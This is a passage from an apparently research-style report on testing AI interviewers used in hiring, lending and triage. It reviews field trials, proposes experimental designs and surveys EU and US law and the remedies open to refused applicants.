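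Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is one in which testers write the patient's answers in advance and let the model ask for them. What the model learns then depends on its questions, but no language model has to improvise the replies. However, if the script answers "I don't know" to a good question that nobody foresaw, the test penalises the model for asking it. The testers should therefore read the unanswered questions and extend the script.

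Combining methods also reduces the amount of testing needed. Testing 200 records with two openings, three repeats and two patient models takes 2,400 interviews for each system. A buyer can start by testing systems on full records, which takes little work, and drop any that misjudge them badly. The buyer can then use interviews with scripted answers to eliminate systems that ask poor questions, and test only the remaining few with the full range of simulated people.

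## Trials with real applicants and patients

Trials with real people can measure how many lose patience and hang up, and how well those who are hired do the job. Simulations can't measure either, because simulated respondents don't lose patience or go on to do the job. Trials also show whether a system that does well on a benchmark helps the employer or patient who uses it.

### An AI interviewer with human judges

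*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a trial with a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. From March to June 2025, the company randomly assigned 40,103 applications to interviews with a voice AI and 13,557 to interviews with human recruiters. In a third group of 13,396, applicants could choose. The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide of up to 14 topics and could adapt their follow-up questions, for example to ask about a gap in employment. A human recruiter made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

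The table compares the two assigned groups. The margins of error are 95 percent margins calculated from the published counts.

| Per 1,000 applications | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 97 | 87 | 10 (± 6) |
| Started the job | 66 | 56 | 10 (± 5) |
| Still employed after a month | 54 | 46 | 8 (± 4) |

The recruiters don't seem to have made more offers by lowering their standards. About 56 percent of offers after AI interviews led to at least a month's work, compared with 53 percent after human interviews. A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. However, a month is a short test in an industry with very high turnover. *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* (Benzell and Fradkin) points out that only about 2 percent of applicants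 in the human group still had the job 120 days after being hired.

The trial supports letting an AI ask the questions while people judge the answers, but it didn't test an AI's verdicts. Recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews they hadn't conducted, and that difference alone could change the verdict. Another group, in which one recruiter asked the questions and another judged the answers, would have separated this effect from the effect of the AI interviewer.

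The recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. Among people who applied in person, they gave the AI's interviews an average score of 2.01 out of 3 and their own 1.90. When deciding on offers, they gave less weight to the AI's interviews than to their own and more weight to the language test.

Benzell and Fradkin note that timing may also have mattered, because the AI could call applicants at any hour. Among successful remote applicants, the median wait for an interview was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 days with a recruiter, though the AI group then waited longer for a decision (a median of 6.7 days, against 2.6). Some of the extra hires may have come from the AI reaching applicants before competing employers did, not from the questions it asked.

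### More consistent questions

Jabarian and Henkel had transcripts for 34,109 applications. The AI's interviews covered a median of nine topics, and the recruiters' covered five. Part of the gap arose because recruiters ended about 25 percent of their interviews early when the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while the AI did so in about 7 percent. Continuing such an interview gives the judge more information about borderline applicants but wastes the time of those who clearly don't qualify.

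The 2026 version attributes the AI's advantage to interviews that were more consistent than the recruiters' but still responsive to each applicant. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a blog post about the trial, gives second-hand figures for consistency. The correlation between the order of topics and the guide's order was 0.53 in the AI's interviews and 0.33 in the recruiters'. The AI may therefore have done better partly because it adapted less than the recruiters did. The trial had no group that got fixed questions, so it can't show whether adapting helped.

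It also cannot show how the choice of interviewer affected any one applicant. The offer rates, 97 per 1,000 with the AI and 87 with recruiters, are consistent with two extremes. For every 1,000 applicants, the AI might have brought offers to 10 extra people while everyone the recruiters would have picked still got one. Or it might have brought offers to 97 people the recruiters would have rejected, while all 87 people the recruiters would have picked got none. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but there could be a lot of path dependence even though the average offer rate rose.

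Some applicants may well have lost out, even though applicants gained on average. In 5 percent of the AI's interviews, the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and in 7 percent the system failed. The main comparison includes these applicants, so the average gain already accounts for any losses among them.

The results also come from one kind of job. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study.) After reading the paper, Fradkin was 75 percent confident that AI interviews better than people for call centres, up from 20 percent, but only 5 percent confident for jobs in general, up from 1 percent.

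### Applicants who leave before the verdict

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of *Better Together*, reports two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1. The platform's AI asks an opening question about each skill the job requires, adapts its follow-up questions, and rates the applicant on each skill.

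The first experiment covered 1,108 people who had completed an AI interview for one of four technical jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to one of two groups. In one group, recruiters saw only the CV and a score based on it. In the other, they also saw the AI's report. The recruiters drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed the finalists without knowing which group they came from. Among finalists whose recruiters had seen the AI's report, 46 percent passed, compared with 29 percent in the other group. The researchers estimated the difference at 17.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from near zero to about 35 points.

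In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior software job, and a random group had to complete the AI interview before a recruiter considered them. The pass rate for finalists from that group was 20 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 23 points, so chance could explain the difference.

The hiring manager's verdicts are stronger evidence than a recruiter's opinion of a report, because the manager never saw the report. But in both experiments, recruiters in the comparison group drew up their shortlists without information from an interview. The experiments therefore suggest that an AI interview adds information to a CV, but they can't show whether the adaptive follow-up questions contributed any of it. The benefit may also be smaller for experienced applicants. Aka and colleagues used past data to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured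 how often the prediction ranked a person who passed above one who failed. Adding the AI's report raised this from 62 to 79 percent for junior candidates, but only from 78 to 86 percent for the others.

About 75 percent of the people invited to the AI interview, which takes 30 to 40 minutes, did not complete it, and pass rates among finalists do not count them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. Without an AI interview, the recruiter shortlists ten people and five pass. With one, only 250 people finish, 25 of them suitable, and seven of the ten finalists pass. The employer sees the pass rate rise from 50 to 70 percent, but 75 suitable people have dropped out, and there is no verdict on them to audit.

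Aka and colleagues think the applicants who drop out are mostly those less keen to change jobs. Five months later, 16 percent of the dropouts listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21 percent of those who had finished the interview and failed it. The difference fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Education, experience, gender and CV quality together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who dropped out, so the reasons remain largely unknown. Some people may have left because the interview didn't work with their screen reader or they had no quiet room.

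Some applicants would also have left without any interview. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to record answers with no interviewer present, attend a live online interview with a person, or have no interview. About 85 percent continued when there was no interview, 68 percent with a live one and 40 percent with a recorded one. Only 94 people were in the live group, so its figure could be off by about 9 percentage points.

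The recorded interviews deterred many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete them. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people, participants assumed that employers invite more candidates to recorded interviews and that their own chances would therefore be lower. They also thought the process less fair.

A recorded interview doesn't adapt, so applicants might be more or less likely to drop out when an AI responds to them in real time. A buyer can measure the AI interview's effect on drop-out by randomly excusing some applicants from it, as Avery and colleagues did, and should compare the rates for each group of applicants as well as overall.

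### When an AI scores the answers

Avery and colleagues also compared how professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found work, and at what level, a year later.

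The recruiters' scores also depended on the order of the answers. If they liked an applicant's first answer, they tended to score the later ones highly, while the AI scored each answer more independently. Replacing an AI judge with a person therefore doesn't remove the risk that the first answer decides the overall judgment.

However, applicants who find jobs don't necessarily do them well. Most Fortune 100 companies use this AI tool, so its scores may partly predict which applicants similar software will favour at other companies. The tool also scored each applicant's recording only after it was complete, so the experiment doesn't show how well an AI judges evidence that it has selected itself.

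No AI in these experiments both chose the questions and made the final decision. Zhao and Wei reviewed 40 works and found none that established that an AI can safely make final employment decisions.

### Members of the public who consult a chatbot

The health study by Bean and colleagues also compared real participants with simulated ones. In this study, the person starts the conversation and makes the decision. The researchers randomly assigned the real participants to use one of three language models or any other source they liked, such as a search engine. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain.

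When the models worked alone, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, according to Reuters (2026). Participants who used the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5 percent. The models were no better than other sources at helping people choose the right level of care. The researchers' online summary goes further than this result and says that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgement.

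The study suggests that doing well on complete case files isn't enough reason to approve a triage system. But the participants decided what to tell the chatbot, so the study didn't test adaptive triage. A system that asked about every topic on a required list might have found the facts that many of them left out. The participants also weren't ill. Someone in real pain may describe it better than a person reading from a script, or may be too frightened to answer carefully.

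These results don't carry over to loans, where the outcome takes much longer to appear and a mistaken approval can leave the borrower in debt. The hiring trials give a lender a reason to run its own trials, but they aren't evidence that its interview works.

### What applicants notice

Jabarian and Henkel surveyed applicants after their interviews. Those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural, but were about as willing to recommend the company (8.97 out of 10, against 8.84 for those interviewed by humans). In the AI group, 3.3 percent felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6 percent in the human group, though that 6 percent was just 22 people. Only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey, and people who disliked the AI enough to hang up may have been less likely to answer.

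When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent picked the AI, perhaps because it was available immediately. Those who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on data from this trial, in which weaker applicants lose out if employers treat the choice as a clue to ability. An employer that offers a choice should therefore hide the applicant's decision from whoever judges the interview.

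People who post about AI interviews online are much less positive. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) analysed 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies about interviews in which applicants answer an AI system without a live interviewer. About 25 percent concerned feeling disrespected, while 14 percent expressed acceptance. These shares depend heavily on who was posting. On a forum for people critical of work, 44 percent concerned disrespect, compared with 14 percent on one for career guidance.

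The researchers also interviewed 17 applicants. Many had expected something like ChatGPT and were disappointed by a system that sounded conversational but was rigid and impersonal. Some had looked for ways to trick it, and neurodivergent applicants described being excluded. The researchers also tested new interface designs with 180 people, who felt more in control when they could edit their answers.

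These applicants wanted more adaptation, but they may still object to being asked different questions than other applicants. Most have no way of knowing what others were asked. Jabarian and Henkel report survey results on how relevant the questions seemed and how well the follow-ups flowed, but not on whether applicants minded unequal questioning.

People can also perceive bias when the main questions are identical. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, 215 people had an interview with a lifelike AI avatar and then received the same scripted rejection. Those interviewed by an avatar of a different race perceived more ethnic bias. Complaints are worth investigating, but satisfaction scores can't replace paired tests of the questions.

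### A trial of the questioning itself

An employer could test adaptive questioning directly as follows:

1. Write one question pool and choose the best fixed set of 12 questions from it.
2. Randomly assign each applicant to the fixed set or to 12 questions that the system chooses from the same pool. Use the same voice, software, explanation and waiting time for both groups.
3. Give the answers to judges who took no part in the interviews. Each judge gets a mixture from both groups, arranged by topic and without labels.
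4. Count everyone from the moment of assignment, including those who never start or who hang up.
5. Pay all applicants to complete a short sample of the work, whatever the verdict.
6. Give a random sample of rejected applicants a final interview with a person who doesn't know about the rejection.

Asking both groups the same number of questions separates the effect of the choice of questions from the effect of the stopping rule. A third group could get the adaptive version with its stopping rule on. Judges may still recognise an adaptive interview from an unusual follow-up, so the employer should ask them to guess each applicant's group. If they guess right much more than half the time, their expectations could have influenced the verdicts.

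With the work sample, the trial is fairer and needs fewer applicants. If about 9 percent of applicants get offers, measuring a difference in offer rates to within 0.8 percentage points takes nearly 10,000 applicants per group. A higher offer rate also isn't necessarily better. With about 1,000 applicants per group, the employer can measure how well the verdicts in each group correlate with performance on the work sample, and estimate the difference between those correlations to within about 0.08.

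Following up rejected applicants shows how many suitable people each version misses. Suppose each group has 10,000 applicants and 1,000 offers, and 850 of the people accepted after adaptive interviews are suitable, compared with 800 after fixed ones. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of suitable people, so the adaptive version must have missed about 50 fewer, but it could have missed 200 people or 2,000 in total. If the employer gives a final interview to 600 of the 9,000 applicants rejected in one group and 90 pass, about 1,350 suitable people were rejected in that group, with a margin of error of about 260. The transcripts of those 90 interviews may show which topics the system should have raised.

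Measuring path dependence requires a second interview. The employer could invite 600 random applicants back a week later, start half of the interviews with the same question as before and half with a different one, and count the better of each applicant's two verdicts. Applicants in both halves will remember the first interview, so the difference in how often their verdicts change measures the effect of the opening question, as in the order test. If 15 to 25 percent of verdicts change, the margin of error for this difference is about 6 percentage points. The employer could also tell a random half of all applicants, after their interviews, that other people got different questions, and then ask everyone how fair the process was.

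A clinic can use the same design to test an AI that takes a patient's history before an appointment. Each patient either fills in a fixed form or answers adaptive questions, and a doctor who sees only those answers records a provisional judgement. Another doctor then examines every patient in full, so nobody's care depends on the AI. The clinic should also contact patients a month later, especially those who went home without treatment.

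A lender can't safely approve refused borrowers at random if some are likely to end up in debt, but it could offer small loans to a random sample of those just below the threshold, with a cap on what they can owe. For borrowers further below it, an experienced loan officer could conduct a new interview and check documents. This review wouldn't show who would have repaid, but it could uncover evidence that the system never asked about, such as a signed contract.

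## What the law requires and how a person can challenge the questioning

A trial shows how a system performs on average, but a refused borrower wants to know whether it asked the right questions in their own interview. The law gives limited help with that. Most rules either forbid certain questions or concern the result, and few require a system to ask the question that would have changed the decision.

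### Questions the law forbids

Regulation B, the main US rule on fair lending, forbids lenders from asking whether an applicant plans to have children, and restricts questions about race, religion, national origin and sex. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits employers from asking applicants whether they have a disability before making a job offer, but allows them to ask whether applicants can do the job's tasks. The European Union's 2023 directive on consumer credit bars lenders from using health data or social networks to assess whether someone can repay.

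A lawyer can check a fixed form against these bans once, but an AI interviewer that improvises might ask one applicant in a thousand whether illness caused a gap in their CV. Searching for rare questions in a paired test is therefore also a way to check that the interviewer follows the law. The bans don't help the borrower with the signed contract, whose problem was that the AI never asked the relevant question.

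### What the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Those listed in its *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) include systems that decide admissions or evaluate learning in schools and vocational training, evaluate job candidates, assess people's creditworthiness, or triage patients in emergency healthcare.

Some adaptive exams may fall outside it. A licensing exam run by a professional regulator doesn't clearly belong to an educational institution. An exam that only applies a published formula may not count as AI, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. A lender or employer that uses a language model to interview people would find it much harder to argue that its system isn't AI.

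These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include exams, hiring, credit and emergency triage. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A buyer should ask whether the vendor would treat a new language model or question pool as a significant change.

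A vendor probably can't avoid the duties by splitting the questioning and the judging into separate components. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), linked components that together influence a decision about someone count as one system, and adding a human doesn't change how that system is classified. A preparatory component can be exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence how someone examines the case. An AI interviewer that sends its transcript to a person for judgment would be hard to exempt, because it determines what evidence that person sees. The final guidelines may differ from this draft.

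### Logs, oversight and explanations

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the Act sets minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The provider of an AI interviewer could therefore argue that logging the questions asked, the answers and the verdict is enough, and that it need not log the questions the system rejected. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are inadequate for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from poor delegation or oversight.

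The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. They must also tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The overseer must be able to override the system's output, but the Act doesn't explicitly require that person to be able to reopen an interview.

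The duty most relevant to the choice of questions requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data to include data the system acquires itself, which should cover a borrower's answers. A lender whose system regularly fails to ask freelancers about future income is arguably judging them on inadequate data. The lender could reply that the vendor's selection rule, rather than the lender, controls the questions. No court has tested the argument, since the duty doesn't apply yet.

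People can also request an explanation of a decision that significantly harms them. Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But a lender could accurately describe every factor it considered without mentioning the topics it never asked about.

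It is also unclear when this right starts. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

### Triage software as a medical device

Medical-device law covers the questioning more directly. In the EU, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must show that the device performs safely and must control foreseeable risks. If a triage tool never asks a patient with chest pain about breathlessness and sends the patient home, its questioning has caused a safety failure that the manufacturer must deal with. However, the law gives the patient no right to see the questions that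 the tool rejected.

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules and that the 2028 date applies to them. An emergency triage tool may be both a medical device and an Annex III system. The amending regulation directs the provider of such a tool to the device assessment procedure but sets no separate date for tools in both categories, so a cautious provider would prepare for the earlier date, December 2027.

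US rules are looser for simple tools. In its 2022 policy on medical software, the Food and Drug Administration said it didn't intend to enforce device requirements against apps that use a symptom questionnaire to recommend a type of healthcare facility. The agency may therefore never review the questions in such an app. The same policy may not cover a chatbot that diagnoses a heart attack.

### New York City's bias audits

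New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio between these shares, but many employers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

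Suppose an AI interviewer passes 100 of 400 men and 96 of 400 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.96, so the audit shows little disparity. Suppose also that the system asked women about employment gaps twice as often as it asked men, and that 120 women would have passed if it had asked both groups the same questions. The audit would miss this because it compares only the two groups' results, not the questions they were asked.

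Candidates must get at least 10 business days' notice. The notice must state the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, which could prompt someone to prepare relevant evidence. It must also explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the city's rules don't require the employer to offer one.

*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. Since January 2026, the city has started its own investigations and issued its first substantial fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

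### Unequal results and the federal retreat

US law also recognises disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes the three steps of a claim. First, the applicant identifies a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by proposing a less harmful alternative that meets the employer's needs but that the employer refused to adopt.

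A rule for choosing follow-up questions could be the practice challenged in a disparate-impact claim. Suppose an AI interviewer spends more time on employment gaps, and this lowers women's pass rate. Applicants could propose a fixed set of questions as the alternative, if it predicts job performance equally well. But they would need interview logs to connect the lower pass rate to the questions. They would have no disparate-impact claim if men and women passed at equal rates.

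The federal government has largely withdrawn from this area. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department argued in a memo that federal guidelines on enforcing the doctrine conflict with Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination. According to Mills, attorneys general from 14 states replied in September that the doctrine remains valid and enforceable. For credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B.

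Applicants can still bring their own employment claims. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so an employer that deliberately has its system ask only women about childcare can't defend itself by pointing to equal pass rates.

### Workday and Eightfold

The two leading US lawsuits over AI hiring concern screening and scoring. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that Workday's software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists three disputed features, none of which conducts interviews. Two compare applications with job postings, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters.

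The court has ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, but rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). It hasn't decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have done so.

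*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes a further ruling in June 2026. The judge allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software treats details such as employment gaps as evidence of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal over the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

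On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to reject the proposed class action and break up the group bringing age claims. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The dispute shows how hard it is for applicants to prove that a tool assessed them, let alone what it should have asked.

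*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, concerns secrecy and errors. The complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers data from sources such as social media and sells employers rankings of job applicants. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), the applicants say that these are consumer reports and that they had no chance to correct mistakes. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it supplies software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). No ruling on the motion appears to have been published.

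If the applicants' theory succeeds, employers would have to give applicants a copy of such a report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors and incomplete items. An interview vendor would have another defence, because the law excludes reports based only on the reporting company's own dealings with a person. Even if applicants won, they wouldn't necessarily learn which questions the vendor's system had rejected.

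Nobody appears to have challenged how an AI interviewer chose its follow-up questions in any reported case. The closest is *Baker v. CVS Health*, in which a job applicant alleged that recorded video questions about integrity, together with software that analysed his answers, amounted to an illegal lie detector test in Massachusetts. A judge allowed the case to proceed in 2024, but it concerned the purpose of the test and a missing legal notice, not adaptive questioning. In 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against Intuit and the interview company HireVue on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman. The complaint concerned captions and how the software assessed her speech.

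### Professional standards for tests

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published in 2014 by three American professional associations, address the questioning more directly than most of these laws. Under the *Standards*, developers of adaptive tests should document how the test selects questions, where it starts, when it stops, how it produces a score and how it limits the use of each question. They should also provide evidence that scores mean the same thing when people get different questions.

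The first requirement would suit an AI interviewer well because the vendor can document its prompt, required topics and stopping rule even if a language model writes the questions. The second is much harder to meet because an improvised question has no measured difficulty. A vendor that can't show that scores from different interviews are comparable shouldn't use them to rank applicants.

These standards aren't law, and they don't give a rejected applicant a right to new questions. But a lender or employer buying a system can write them into the contract and require the vendor to supply the evidence before the first interview. The buyer could then enforce the vendor's duty without waiting for the AI Act.

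### What a refused borrower can find out

Suppose the freelancer with the signed contract applies in the United States. The lender must normally notify the freelancer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses the loan, Regulation B requires it to either give the specific, main reasons or explain how to request them. It can't just say that the freelancer's score was too low. However, the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the freelancer, so "irregular income" could be enough. That reason would be accurate, but the freelancer wouldn't learn from it that a contract for future work might have changed the decision.

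The borrower's next step is to ask for the file. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the borrower can get a free copy by asking within 60 days, and can dispute errors in it. Federal law gives borrowers no general right to a transcript of the interview, so it is worth saving one while answering. Regulation B requires lenders to keep for 25 months the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application, which helps if the case goes to court.

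A borrower in the EU can use data protection law to obtain their personal data, such as recorded answers and a predicted rent. If the decision was fully automated, the borrower can also ask for an explanation of the logic. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this explanation must cover the procedure and principles the company actually applied. That requires more than a short list of reasons, but it doesn't clearly extend to every question the system evaluated but didn't ask.

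With a full transcript, the borrower may notice that the system didn't ask about future work. But the transcript won't show whether the system asked other freelancers about it, or why it left the question out.

### Getting the missing fact considered

The borrower can send the contract with a new application. Regulation B also requires lenders to consider, on request, evidence that a credit history gives a misleading picture of someone's creditworthiness. This rule would help a borrower whose old debt was a clerical error, but it doesn't clearly cover future income.

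European borrowers have stronger rights. If their personal data is incomplete for the lender's purpose, they can add a statement to complete it. Under the 2023 consumer credit directive, which national laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers assessed by automated processing can also ask for a person to intervene. They can get an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. But the directive doesn't explicitly require the reviewer to ask new questions.

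Colorado's AI Act was meant to give people who were refused loans a chance to correct errors in the data and appeal to a person. A federal judge stayed its enforcement in April 2026, while the state considered replacing it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*.

An invented example shows how much the form of review matters. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 borrowers, including 100 it would have accepted if it had asked one more question. Only 20 of those 100 appeal. Without help, 40 percent would guess which missing fact to send. A fixed form would ask about that fact in 60 percent of cases, and a skilled reviewer would find it in 80 percent.

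| Remedy | Wrongly refused borrowers it reaches | Refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rereads the record | 20 | 0 |
| The borrower can add evidence | 20 | 8 |
| A second interview uses a fixed form | 20 | 12 |
| A reviewer asks new questions | 20 | 16 |
| Everyone gets the fixed form before a refusal | 100 | 60 |

Rereading the record corrects nothing because the refusal is consistent with the answers in it. The reviewer works best among the appeals, but the fixed form helps far more people when the lender uses it before refusing anyone. However, the other 900 refused borrowers then have to answer it too. A lender can reduce that burden by asking only about topics that the first interview missed and that could reverse the verdict.

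The right to add evidence would work better if the refusal letter listed the topics the system did not ask about. A borrower who read "We did not ask about signed future contracts or savings" would know what to send.

A human reviewer who knows about the refusal may ask questions that presume it was right, as the Swedish police officers did with suspects whom a colleague had decided to apprehend. The reviewer should therefore read the application and write down some questions before seeing the system's verdict. Starting every review with the same core questions would also make confident borrowers less likely to get a better hearing than hesitant ones. The reviewer must then be free to follow up on whatever the borrower says, and must have the authority to reverse the refusal.

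If future income was the deciding factor in 10 of the 16 successful appeals, the lender should add a required question about it. The lender should also contact earlier applicants who weren't asked about it, because most of the people the question would have helped never appealed.
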